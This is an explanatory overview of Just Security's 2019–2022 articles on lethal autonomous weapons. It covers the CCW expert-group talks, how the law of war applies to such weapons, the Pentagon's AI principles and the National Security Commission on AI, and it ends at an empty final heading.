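# Just Security on autonomous weapons talks and US military AI policy, 2019 to 2022

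## Just Security, the Geneva talks and the law of war

Just Security is an online forum on law, rights and national security at New York University School of Law. Between 2019 and 2022 it published a handful of articles on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. During those years, governments argued in Geneva over whether such weapons require new international rules, and the United States wrote principles for its own military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the site's contributors assumed that readers knew how the Geneva talks work and what the law of war requires of an attacker, and the articles are hard to follow without some knowledge of both.

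### Who runs the site and who writes for it

Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, and Steve Vladeck, then a law professor at American University, launched Just Security on 23 September 2013. NYU Law's *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman* lists the site's intended readers as government officials and legislators, foreign policy experts, and journalists who work on US national security. The law school's Reiss Center on Law and Security has housed the site since 2018. Tess Bridgeman, a White House lawyer under Barack Obama, joined Goodman as co-editor-in-chief in 2020, according to NYU Law's *Broadening the Conversation*. Goodman was special counsel to the general counsel of the Department of Defense in 2015 and 2016, according to his Just Security author page, *Ryan Goodman*.

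The contributors, who write in a personal capacity, are former officials, academics, people from civil society organisations and people directly affected by security policy. Under the site's disclaimer, which Policy Commons' *Just Security* reproduces, readers should not attribute an article's views to the editors, other authors or the author's employer. Just Security therefore has no position of its own on autonomous weapons. The disclaimer does not fit well with a speech the site printed in 2019, which Paul Ney gave in his official role as the Defense Department's general counsel.

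### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states adopted on 10 October 1980 and that took effect on 2 December 1983. The United Nations' treaty record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties. The specific bans and limits are in five protocols, which cover fragments that cannot be detected in the body, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. According to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the convention then had 123 parties, of which 91 had joined the protocol on explosive remnants. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states consent to it. Any binding CCW rules on autonomous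 weapons would most likely form a sixth protocol and would bind only the states that joined it.

Autonomous weapons reached the CCW's agenda in 2013, when the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. The experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For the 2016 meeting, the parties allowed the experts for the first time to recommend further work, provided they did so by consensus. The Permanent Mission of Sri Lanka (2015), whose ambassador chaired the meeting that took this decision, published the wording. The experts then agreed on recommendations.

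The United States and Russia were reluctant to create a formal body. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group, the United States called it premature at a preparatory meeting in 2016, and Russia was similarly cautious, pointing out that no standard definition of the weapons existed. Neither blocked it in December 2016, when the Fifth Review Conference created an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (the Group) to meet for ten days the following year under Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The conference had planned two sessions for 2017, with the date of the first depending on finances, but Digital Watch lists only one, a five-day session in November.

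The word "Experts" is slightly misleading, because the Group's members are the CCW's member states. Other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may also attend, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The CCW's parties give the Group a mandate, which they periodically renew, setting what it may discuss or negotiate and for how many days.

### How one state can block a result

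The Group works by consensus, which in practice means that no state objects. The chair circulates a draft report for the delegations to review. If one of them will not accept a paragraph, the chair can soften or delete it; otherwise, the Group ends without an agreed report. The parties also settle the Group's next mandate by consensus, so a single government can narrow the terms of the talks as well as their results. Dustin Lewis, in Just Security's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons* (2020), wrote that any member can "torpedo" a substantive development.

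The consensus rule has a weaker legal basis than its influence on the talks suggests. Under Rule 34 of the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), the conference takes decisions "in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention". Under Article 8, states adopt new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which they had adopted by consensus. Neither provision contains the word "consensus". Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, examined these texts for Disarmament Insight (2011) and concluded that the requirement is firm only for new protocols. By his account, opponents of a strict consensus rule let the convention pass in 1980 because they had few objections to its content, but they reserved their position on the principle. Caughley thought the parties could therefore vote on lesser questions, such as which of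 two rival drafts to work from.

That reading would allow a vote on a mandate or a report, but the parties have not followed it in practice. A majority that forced a vote might win it but lose the military powers whose presence gives the CCW much of its value. The objector's leverage also extends to matters unrelated to weapons. In November 2024, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted the participation of observers, and the parties had to hold the entire meeting in informal mode (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

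If a state vetoes a proposal in the CCW, others can still negotiate a treaty elsewhere. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions adopted their own treaty outside the CCW in 2008. Key producers and users thought that treaty went too far, and some CCW members spent the next few years on a weaker protocol that those states might accept. That effort failed, and none of the five protocols the CCW had in 2016 covers cluster munitions. Anyone who proposes to negotiate on autonomous weapons outside the CCW faces the same trade-off between a strong text and the signatures of the states that matter most.

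### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon, and delegations in Geneva have disagreed about whether they must settle on a definition before doing anything else. Lewis used nearly the same short definition as the one above and pointed out that a handful of systems already meet it. One is the loitering munition, essentially a small aircraft carrying a warhead. Someone launches it towards an area, where it circles for up to several hours while its sensors scan for something that matches its target description. When it finds a match, it dives on it without asking a person for approval.

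Some loitering munitions fall outside the category because they send video back to an operator who approves the strike, so a person has chosen the target. Ordinary armed drones, which crews pilot remotely, do not qualify either, although the site illustrated Lewis's article with one, an MQ-9 Reaper.

In Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks to Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2021), Neil Davison and Jonathan Horowitz presented the case of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a recognised role in interpreting the law of armed conflict. They explained that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly whom, where or when it will strike. Most of the legal argument is based on this lack of knowledge.

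The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. The directive does not ban them, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, a phrase that does not set a specific level. In *LAWS Need Laws*, Hammerton describes the other safeguards: testing, safety features against unintended engagements, and a review before development that is not required for some systems.

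### What a commander must settle before launch

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Ney (2019) explained in *Keynote Address to Israel Defense Forces’ Third International Conference* that the Department of Defense prefers the term "law of war". To see how its rules apply to an autonomous weapon, suppose a commander wants to destroy the enemy's air-defence radars and has a loitering munition that can circle a district for three hours. The munition carries a library of radar signals and dives on any transmitter whose signal matches.

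The first check happens long before this commander is involved. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Schmitt (2013) insists on separating this question from how people use a weapon. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier can murder a civilian with it, whereas biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. Schmitt complains that people confused the two questions in the debate over armed drones.

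The radar-hunting munition would probably pass such a review, because in some places it would hit only military radars. But the reviewers might approve it for open desert and not for cities. The commander then has to know those conditions and check that this district meets them. If engineers have since added new signals to the library, the old review may no longer cover the weapon. Andrea Farrés Jiménez, in Just Security's *Gendering the Legal Review of New Means and Methods of Warfare* (2022), reads the duty to review as extending to digital systems and their training data.

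Compliance with Article 36 is patchy, so in 2016 the CCW's parties resolved to urge states that did not yet conduct reviews to start, and to support them in doing so. The United States, which has never ratified the Protocol, reviews new weapons under its own rules.

Under the next rule, distinction, an attacker may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The commander therefore has to find out what else in the district transmits. A civilian airport's radar might give off a signal close to one in the library, and if the munition cannot tell the two apart, the commander cannot send it there. Hammerton notes that the rule also requires defenders to distinguish their own persons and objects.

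Critics of autonomous weapons argue that using them violates the principle of distinction because the machines cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, answers that this misunderstands the principle, which forbids combatants to make civilians the object of attack or to carry out indiscriminate attacks. The radar case partly supports Wood. If every matching transmitter in the district is military, using a munition that cannot tell military from civilian targets can still comply, because the commander has made the distinction by choosing the place. This works much less well when the targets are people, because whether someone is fighting, fleeing or trying to surrender can change in seconds, and a commander cannot settle that by choosing a district hours earlier.

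Proportionality is harder for the commander to judge, even when the targets are radars. The rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. With an ordinary missile, the commander weighs one strike at one known place. With the loitering munition, the expected harm depends on where a matching signal might appear. Striking a radar in the courtyard of an apartment block would probably harm far more civilians than striking the same radar on a bare hill. The military advantage also changes, because destroying a radar matters a great deal while friendly aircraft are overhead and perhaps very little after they leave. A careful commander would assume the worst plausible location and the lowest plausible military value. If the expected harm looks excessive on those assumptions, the commander has to shrink the district or shorten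 the flight.

The last duty is to take feasible precautions to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. For this launch, the commander might order fresh reconnaissance of the district and choose an hour when few people are about. If the model has a link that lets an operator call off a dive, someone should be monitoring it. The commander should also consider whether another available weapon, such as a piloted drone whose crew could look at the radar before firing, would do the job with less risk to civilians.

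Davison and Horowitz hold that humans, not machines, must apply these rules. The difficult question is how early a person can decide on a strike, and how little they can know about the target, and still have applied the rules. Many of the states that want new law would answer it with a standard called meaningful human control, under which people must keep real control over the use of force. Lewis thought this was perhaps the most pivotal point in the debate. The standard's content and legal status are both disputed.

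### The articles, 2019 to 2022

Two catalogues on the site cover the subject, and neither is complete. The tag page, Just Security's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, has six items from these four years. The AI archive kept by Just Security has only two of the six, but adds one that the tag page lacks. That makes seven:

- 29 March 2019, from a weekly series on the United Nations: Just Security's *National Security at the United Nations This Week*. Most of it concerns a massacre in Mali, the Golan Heights and Syria. Three paragraphs at the end cover that week's session of the Group, including a message from UN Secretary-General António Guterres calling for a legal prohibition and a warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody might be criminally responsible for what the weapons did.
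- 28 May 2019, Paul Ney: the text of the keynote on the law of war, which Ney gave at a conference of the Israel Defense Forces.
- 28 September 2020, Dustin Lewis: *An Enduring Impasse*, on the deadlock in the Group.
- 26 March 2021, Neil Davison and Jonathan Horowitz: *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, a response to the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that the US Congress had created.
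- 27 August 2021, Andrea Farrés Jiménez: Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law*, on bias in AI that helps commanders choose targets. This is the one missing from the tag page.
- 11 September 2021, Tess Bridgeman: Just Security's *Paradigm Shift*, an essay for the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks.
- 23 August 2022, Andrea Farrés Jiménez: *Gendering the Legal Review*, on Article 36, in a series that the site ran jointly with the ICRC.

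Only Lewis's article and the one by Davison and Horowitz are mainly about autonomous weapons. Bridgeman's essay is about the American decision to treat terrorism as a war, and what followed for prosecution, detention and targeted killing. Despite its tag, it does not discuss autonomous weapons. It mentions drones as the means of killing, but people choose the targets.

Other relevant pieces may be missing from both catalogues. Just Security's reply to Ney, *A Critique of Defense Dept General Counsel Ney’s Remarks*, is missing from both, though it covers only civilian deaths and urban warfare. The archive also lists AI articles from these years on related subjects, including five by Corin Stone in 2021 on AI in the intelligence agencies. Coverage increased soon afterwards, with nine items on the tag page for 2023 alone. Bridgeman and Goodman (2025) introduced a dedicated AI programme only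 in January 2025, in *Announcing Just Security’s Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative*.

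## The guiding principles and the dispute over new law, 2019 to 2020

On 28 May 2019, Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave the keynote speech at an Israel Defense Forces conference. The law and security site Lawfare published the text that day in *Defense Department General Counsel Remarks at IDF Conference*, introduced by Jurecic (2019), and Just Security ran two critical responses. In one part of the speech, Ney summarized the American case against writing new rules for autonomous weapons. The Group was midway through its 2019 talks, which ended with agreement on eleven principles but not on what to develop from them.

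### Ney's argument

Ney assumed that the law of war is already complete. Where no specific rule covers a weapon, he argued, the law's fundamental principles do, so lawyers should explain how those principles apply to a new technology rather than look for gaps. Ney conceded that a lot depends on this assumption, because anyone who thinks the law has a gap will want a new rule to fill it. But a government that wants no new rule also has a motive for finding no gap, and each state helps to shape customary law by declaring what it thinks the law is.

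Ney then claimed that autonomy had improved people's control over the use of force, since software can be faster and more accurate than a person working by hand. Many delegations in Geneva had assumed that autonomy reduces human control, or that a weapon with an autonomous function takes decisions away from people. Whether a commander has delegated a decision to a machine depends more on how the commander uses the weapon than on what functions it has.

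Ney therefore argued that human control "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". The existing treaties are meant to secure distinction, proportionality and precautions, rather than to increase human control as such, so he considered human control worth having when it helps achieve those aims.

Finally, Ney argued that military and humanitarian interests converge. The Pentagon's law of war manual defines humanity as the principle that forbids suffering unnecessary for a legitimate military purpose. Ney expected better military technology to improve compliance with the law of war, because professional armies do not want to waste force or kill civilians. One example was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects in surveillance video and might help commanders notice civilians. Ney wanted states to review new weapons rigorously and not rush to set international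 standards.

This is the weakest of the four steps. Much of the harmony comes from defining humanity so that it never forbids anything an army needs. A weapon can also become more effective in ways that don't help civilians, for example by letting a force strike more targets in a day without checking each one any better.

Ney also thought that states which conduct military operations should lead in making this law. In the Group, however, a state with no advanced weapons can block a text as easily as the United States can.

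### Rockets, tanks and people

The first weapon Ney cited was the Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, which shoots down incoming projectiles that human gunners are too slow to hit by hand. The system is useful, but it shows a gain in human *control* only if control means getting the result one wanted. Its targeting problem is also about the easiest there is, because a mortar round in flight is never a civilian and cannot surrender. The danger to bystanders comes mostly from the system hitting something else in the air or from its own rounds coming down. Armies have precautions for both, such as warnings to civilian air traffic and ammunition that destroys itself in flight.

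The second example, munitions that "lock on" to tanks, warships or aircraft, is ambiguous. If a gunner picks out a tank and the missile only tracks it, a person has selected the target and the missile is not an autonomous weapon. A munition that searches an area and attacks any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon, but its target is a large military object that few other things resemble.

The American delegation later drew this line itself in a statement to the Group, *An exploration of the potential challenges posed by emerging technologies* (2020), which separated three uses of the technology: hitting a specific target or group that the operator intends to strike, informing human decisions, and selecting and engaging targets when the operator had no specific one in mind. Locking on to a chosen tank belongs to the first use and Project Maven to the second. Only the rocket-defence system,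 or a munition that finds its own tanks, comes near the third, which is the one critics worry about. The delegation listed for further work the question of when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that a target is a military objective. Ney's examples depended on the answer, which the United States was still asking other states to help find sixteen months after his speech.

Ney's argument holds up reasonably well for attacks on military equipment in places where nothing else resembles it, but the examples offer almost no support for applying it to weapons that select people. A tank is military wherever it is, but a sensor that detects a rifle may have found a farmer carrying it for protection. According to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), participants noted that autonomous systems might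 move from striking objects to striking people.

The critique of Ney that Just Security ran that week, by Rutgers University law professor Adil Ahmad Haque, addressed none of this and kept to civilian deaths and urban warfare. On civilian deaths, Haque argued that the Pentagon's compliance programmes prove little because they faithfully carry out a mistaken reading of the law. *DoD's interpretation of the Law of War isn't "Garbage in/Garbage out"* (2019), a reply on Duke University's Lawfire blog, named Haque and disputed his critique at length, defending the Pentagon's reading mainly on who counts as a fighter and on the use of explosive weapons in cities. A second Just Security response, *Revisiting General Counsel Ney's Speech in Light of New Pentagon Leadership*, complained that Ney had attacked straw men and mentioned AI only in passing.

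One of Haque's points does apply to autonomous weapons. Haque says the Pentagon rejects the customary duty to treat a person as a civilian in cases of doubt. Soldiers face such doubts one at a time, but for a weapon that selects people as targets, someone has to decide in advance how certain the software must be before it attacks. The Pentagon's reading would allow a lower threshold than Haque's. Whether existing law is sufficient, as Ney says it is, therefore depends partly on whose reading of it the engineers follow.

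### The eleven principles

In 2018, the Group had drawn up ten "possible" guiding principles. In August 2019, it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, and the CCW's parties endorsed the set that November. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reproduce the text. In short:

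- (a) IHL continues to apply fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, throughout a weapon's life cycle, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Human–machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It may take various forms at various stages, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do.
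- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including by keeping them within a responsible human chain of command.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances.
- (f) States that develop or acquire the weapons should consider physical security, hacking, false data, proliferation and the risk that terrorists might obtain them.
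- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL.
- (i) Policy measures should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (j) The talks should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the issue, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

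The principles are not binding, and the Group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Several repeat existing law. Principle (h) is optimistic about technology, as Ney was, but principle (k) is hard to reconcile with his speech, which dismissed as "oft-parroted" the idea that the law of war balances military and humanitarian interests. The United States had accepted principle (k)'s wording in 2018 and did so again in 2019.

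The addition was principle (c). Most states wanted to talk about "human control", a phrase the Group had used in earlier reports. The American delegation insisted on removing it as a stand-alone phrase from the 2019 report, over objections from Brazil and Costa Rica, and "human–machine interaction" replaced it as the general term. The new term commits states to much less, because any weapon that a person switches on involves some human–machine interaction. Principle (c) therefore effectively requires only that the result comply with the law.

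France and Germany had been calling for a political declaration, which would bind governments politically but not legally. In 2019, through the Alliance for Multilateralism, they presented the eleven principles as such a declaration. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) objected that the two governments could now say they had delivered the declaration they had promised, although the text had not changed. (Article 36 is a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews.) The opening words of the principles describe them as guidance for the Group's continuing work, and two of them refer to "potential policy measures" still to come.

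Article 36 is right about the text, because the principles were meant to guide a negotiation and are not its outcome. But the Alliance did ask states in its declaration to elaborate and expand the principles, so it did not treat the work as finished.

Article 36 reviewed the principles and found little substance in most of them. Principle (a) rebutted a claim no state had ever made, that IHL did not apply, and it left out human rights law, which matters when police use such weapons. Principle (c) was a useful placeholder, but "operational context" could mean anything from one particular attack to the fact that a weapon will operate at sea. Article 36 criticized principle (h) most strongly. A commander can always comply with the law by not attacking, so no commander needs new technology to comply, and the governments promoting the principle would never admit to having a compliance problem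 for technology to solve. That is a fair point about legal duty, and it applies to Ney's argument too. It doesn't rule out a narrower claim, which Article 36 accepts, that a new weapon may put civilians at less risk than an older one.

### The mandate for 2020 and 2021

The November 2019 meeting also had to decide the Group's next steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* (2019), the parties could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument. They settled on a mandate that almost every delegation could interpret as supporting its own position.

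Under its first part, carried over from 2016, the Group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". This wording called for agreement on possible recommendations about options, not on rules, and did not include the word "negotiate". Under the second part, the Group was to draw on the guiding principles, its earlier conclusions and its legal, technological and military work for the "clarification, consideration and development" of a "normative and operational framework" for these weapons.

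Delegations disagreed over including the word "development". The chair and many states wanted it because clarifying and considering a framework need not change anything. Russia replied that the Group could not enlarge its own mandate and that the decision belonged to the Review Conference in 2021. Supporters of a treaty got the word included, but their opponents could use it just as well, because a "normative and operational framework" can be a treaty or a collection of good military practice. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's chapter in the following year's edition of the same yearbook, reports that in 2020 Australia, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States argued for developing such a framework instead of a legally binding instrument.

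The parties also argued about how many days to meet. Nearly all wanted thirty days over the two years. Only Russia insisted on twenty, citing the CCW's poor finances. The parties agreed on ten days in 2020 and between ten and twenty in 2021, and left the exact number for 2021 to the annual meeting in November 2020.

### Lewis on the deadlock

The Group next met from 21 to 25 September 2020, and three days later Just Security published Dustin Lewis's *An Enduring Impasse on Autonomous Weapons*. Lewis traced the deadlock to the dispute over definitions and to disagreement about what existing law permits, requires and prohibits, and therefore about whether that law is adequate. The legal arguments mostly concerned the conduct of attacks, the review of weapons, and the responsibility of individuals and states.

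The two causes are harder to separate than Lewis's account suggests, because a definition also decides what a treaty would restrict, and a state content with existing law loses nothing if the argument over definitions never ends. In 2019, India proposed treating the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic. Costa Rica and Peru reasonably found that too narrow, because it could exclude loitering munitions already in use and leave a treaty to govern mostly weapons that did not yet exist. Russia held up a late-night session that August by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic, since many existing weapons have it.

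Lewis sorted the states into three camps. The United States, Russia and a few others, including Australia and Israel, thought existing law was mostly sufficient. Dozens of states wanted new rules, and Austria, Brazil and Chile had called for negotiations on a binding instrument to secure meaningful human control. A sizeable middle group wanted more detailed discussion but no new instrument yet. Some of its members feared that American and Russian stubbornness would drive supporters of a binding instrument out of the CCW, leaving two sets of rules, one of them possibly unworkable.

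This is a good description of the divide, but it leaves out China. At the same session, China called for a legally binding instrument modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty and reviewed the session with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The divide was therefore not simply between military powers and everyone else.

Lewis saw little difference between the American and Russian claims that autonomy helps armies obey the law. The United States cited specific mechanisms: munitions that destroy themselves after a set time, AI that identifies objects in imagery to make commanders more aware of civilians, and automated target identification and tracking. All of these were to be used after extensive testing and within preset limits. Russia asserted that its existing highly autonomous systems already contributed significantly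 to distinction and proportionality by removing errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state or by "ethical, religious or moral attitudes".

It is odd that Russia counted that last item only as a source of risk, because an operator's moral attitudes can lead to a bad strike but can also lead the operator to refuse an unlawful order. The wording was deliberate, since the Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) repeats the idea a year later. The American claims are more plausible because they describe how the benefit would arise. For example, a shell that destroys itself in the air is safer than one that lands on a street. The reasoning is weaker for software that chooses what to hit.

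Treaty supporters questioned whether anyone could satisfactorily verify such claims. Lewis gave this doubt a single sentence, and it deserved more. Testing the claims would require comparing civilian harm from similar attacks with and without the autonomous function, and the armed forces hold nearly all of that information. In his speech, Ney rejected outside reports of civilian deaths as evidence of American violations because observers rarely know what a commander intended or what precautions the force took, and cannot find out when precautions succeeded. If so, they cannot check the humanitarian benefits of autonomy either. Legal reviews do not solve this problem while states conduct them in private, and Chile and Switzerland complained in September 2020 about how little of them anyone could see.

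### Meaningful human control

The proposed standard of meaningful human control had a lot of support. By Human Rights Watch's count, at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke in September 2020 used the term "human control", and at least 16 of them referred to "meaningful" human control.

Those figures are weaker evidence of support for a treaty than they seem, because a government could favor the phrase without wanting it in a binding text. India, Japan and the Netherlands are among the sixteen, and all three opposed moving to treaty negotiations at that stage.

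Supporters took the phrase to mean, at least in part, that an operator should understand how the weapon works, what it might treat as a target and the surroundings in which it will operate. The weapon should behave predictably, a person should be able to intervene after launch, and there should be limits on where, for how long and against what it can operate. Several of these requirements would change how armies use existing weapons. In the 2019 talks, some delegations pointed out that many existing weapons cannot be supervised in real time, and others that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can stop it. A strict duty to be able to intervene would therefore cover far more than autonomous weapons, while a loose one might add little to the existing duty to take precautions.

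The United States preferred the term "human judgement" and told the September session that IHL contains no requirement of human control as such. Ney's view gained support on this narrow point. Bruun lists, among the areas of agreement in 2020, that human control is a means of ensuring compliance with IHL, not an end in itself. Human control may still be indispensable as a means, however. Italy argued at the September session that the assessments IHL requires in a specific environment are possible only with human judgement. If that is right, a duty to obey IHL already includes a duty to keep people in control.

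Sri Lanka's delegation also objected that, however precise the weapon, the real issue was whether it is appropriate to let a machine decide if a person lives or dies. At least thirteen states objected to using autonomous weapons against people. For those who share Sri Lanka's reasoning, human control is partly an end in itself, and evidence that machines make fewer mistakes would not change their minds. Ney's only answer to them in his speech was that existing treaties do not adopt their view, which is why they wanted a new treaty.

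### Russia's absence and the postponed meeting

Russia did not attend the September session, the first meeting of the Group it had missed. Lewis could find no public explanation. In the final session, Chile's delegate called for the return of "the bear that's not in the room". Lewis considered whether the delegate was worried that the absence would delay the Group's work, or that Russia might be preparing to leave the Group or even shut it down for everyone.

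The dispute over the session's format offers a more ordinary explanation. Because of the pandemic, few delegates attended in Geneva and others joined by video. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020) had reported before the session that Russia opposed virtual meetings and had suggested postponing the talks until 2021. In the months after the session, Russia objected to the hybrid format and insisted that the meeting had had "no official status", which would mean that the Group had done no official work in 2020. Russia set out this position in a paper dated 13 April 2021.

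The dispute helped to disrupt the next meetings. The Group was due to meet again on 2 to 6 November 2020, and the CCW's annual meeting was to follow on 11 to 13 November, but neither took place as planned. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2020) gives COVID-19 as the reason for postponing the annual meeting, while Human Rights Watch reports that the disagreement over the status of the September meeting contributed. The two explanations are compatible. Bruun suspects that some states, Russia in particular, may have exploited the procedural argument to halt the process. The suspicion is reasonable, given Russia's earlier fight for fewer meeting days. But Pakistan and Venezuela, which wanted a treaty, also criticised online and hybrid meetings, as did South Africa, citing time differences and unequal access to technology.

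Because of the delay, the Group lost half of its ten meeting days for 2020 and the annual meeting that was supposed to set its time for 2021. The parties agreed in writing on dates and office holders only in April 2021, eight months before the Review Conference that was to receive the Group's recommendations. Russia stayed in the talks, and in its September 2021 paper it called the CCW the "optimal forum" for the subject and said that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

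## The Pentagon's AI principles and the National Security Commission, 2020 to 2021

While American diplomats resisted new rules in Geneva, the Department of Defense was writing principles for its own use of AI. It adopted five on 24 February 2020. Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that the department was then preparing to speed up its use of AI on the battlefield. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, said the principles applied to both combat and non-combat uses, so they would also govern software that predicts when a supply truck will break down.

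### The five principles and the Board's draft

The principles began as a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Defense Department's leaders. Over fifteen months, the Board held two public listening sessions, took nearly 200 pages of public comments and tested the principles on policy scenarios, including in a classified session. It published the proposal as *AI Principles* in October 2019. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* shows that it kept the Board's five headings and edited the text under each.

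| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Adopted text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People should exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and for its outcomes | Department personnel will exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
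| Traceable | Technical experts understand the technology, its development and its operation, with auditable methods and data | Relevant personnel have that understanding |
| Reliable | An explicit domain of use for each system, with lifelong testing of safety, security and robustness | Explicit uses, with lifelong testing of safety, security and effectiveness |
| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut down one that shows unintended "escalatory or other behavior" | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can shut down one that shows unintended behaviour |

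Most of the edits loosen the text, and removing the word "outcomes" loosens it most. Under the draft, people answer for what the system ends up doing, whereas under the adopted wording an officer who used it with proper care could argue that this was enough. Replacing "avoid" with "minimise" is more realistic, since nobody can remove every bias from a dataset, but the department also cut the reference to harming people, which was the reason to worry about bias. Two changes tighten the text. "Should" became "will", and "relevant personnel" can include the soldier who operates a system as well as the engineers who built it.

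The principles forbid no use of AI, and they leave nearly every hard question to later policy. They require testing but don't specify what score a system has to reach, who must understand it, or how serious its unintended behaviour must be before someone switches it off. Like the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, they call for "appropriate" judgement without setting a level. The Board knew that more work was needed, and its twelve recommendations included benchmarks for reliability, better test methods, a senior steering committee, and a ranking of AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk.

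The principles also differ from the directive in scope because, as the Board pointed out, AI and autonomy are different things. A munition that homes in on radar signals from a fixed list may be an autonomous weapon without containing any AI, in which case only the directive covers it. One that recognises vehicles by machine learning falls under both. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memo that applied the principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the department had not defined the term anywhere.

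Just Security seems to have published no article about the five principles when they came out. Neither its *Artificial Intelligence Archive* nor its page for autonomous weapons lists one, although both lists are incomplete.

### What the Commission found

The National Security Commission on AI published its final report in March 2021. One chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, covered weapons. Its main finding was that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, provided that a human commander or operator authorises their use. The Commission expected the commander, not the machine, to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The commander would stay accountable even if the weapon carried out the later steps of the attack by itself.

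The Commission argued that AI could save civilians, citing a study of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties to misidentified targets. Better recognition software might well have prevented some of them. But the same software could mark suspected targets and leave the decision to fire to a soldier, so the figure supports using AI to help identify targets and is little evidence on whether weapons should fire on their own.

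The Commission was also confident that the Pentagon's existing procedures would keep its autonomous weapons safe and lawful. Some of these procedures, such as legal review, have a long record, but the Pentagon may never have used the one designed specifically for autonomous weapons, which requires senior leaders to approve a weapon before development and again before fielding. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the department had waived it, which the directive allows for urgent military need.

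The Commission was much less confident about other countries. Russia and China had published nothing equivalent to the directive, and the Commission doubted that they would test their weapons as carefully. It worried most about accidental escalation. A weapon might malfunction, two sides' weapons might interact in ways nobody had tested, or a person or machine might misread a signal, and commanders would have little time to de-escalate. The Commission wanted talks with Moscow and Beijing, perhaps leading to an agreement on autonomous incidents modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", built-in limits that would stop a system from escalating without human intervention.

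US policy already required the president's explicit authorisation for any use of nuclear weapons. The Commission recommended that the government publicly affirm that only humans may make this decision, and press Russia and China to do the same. AI could still help with early warning and with checking for false alarms.

### The case against a treaty

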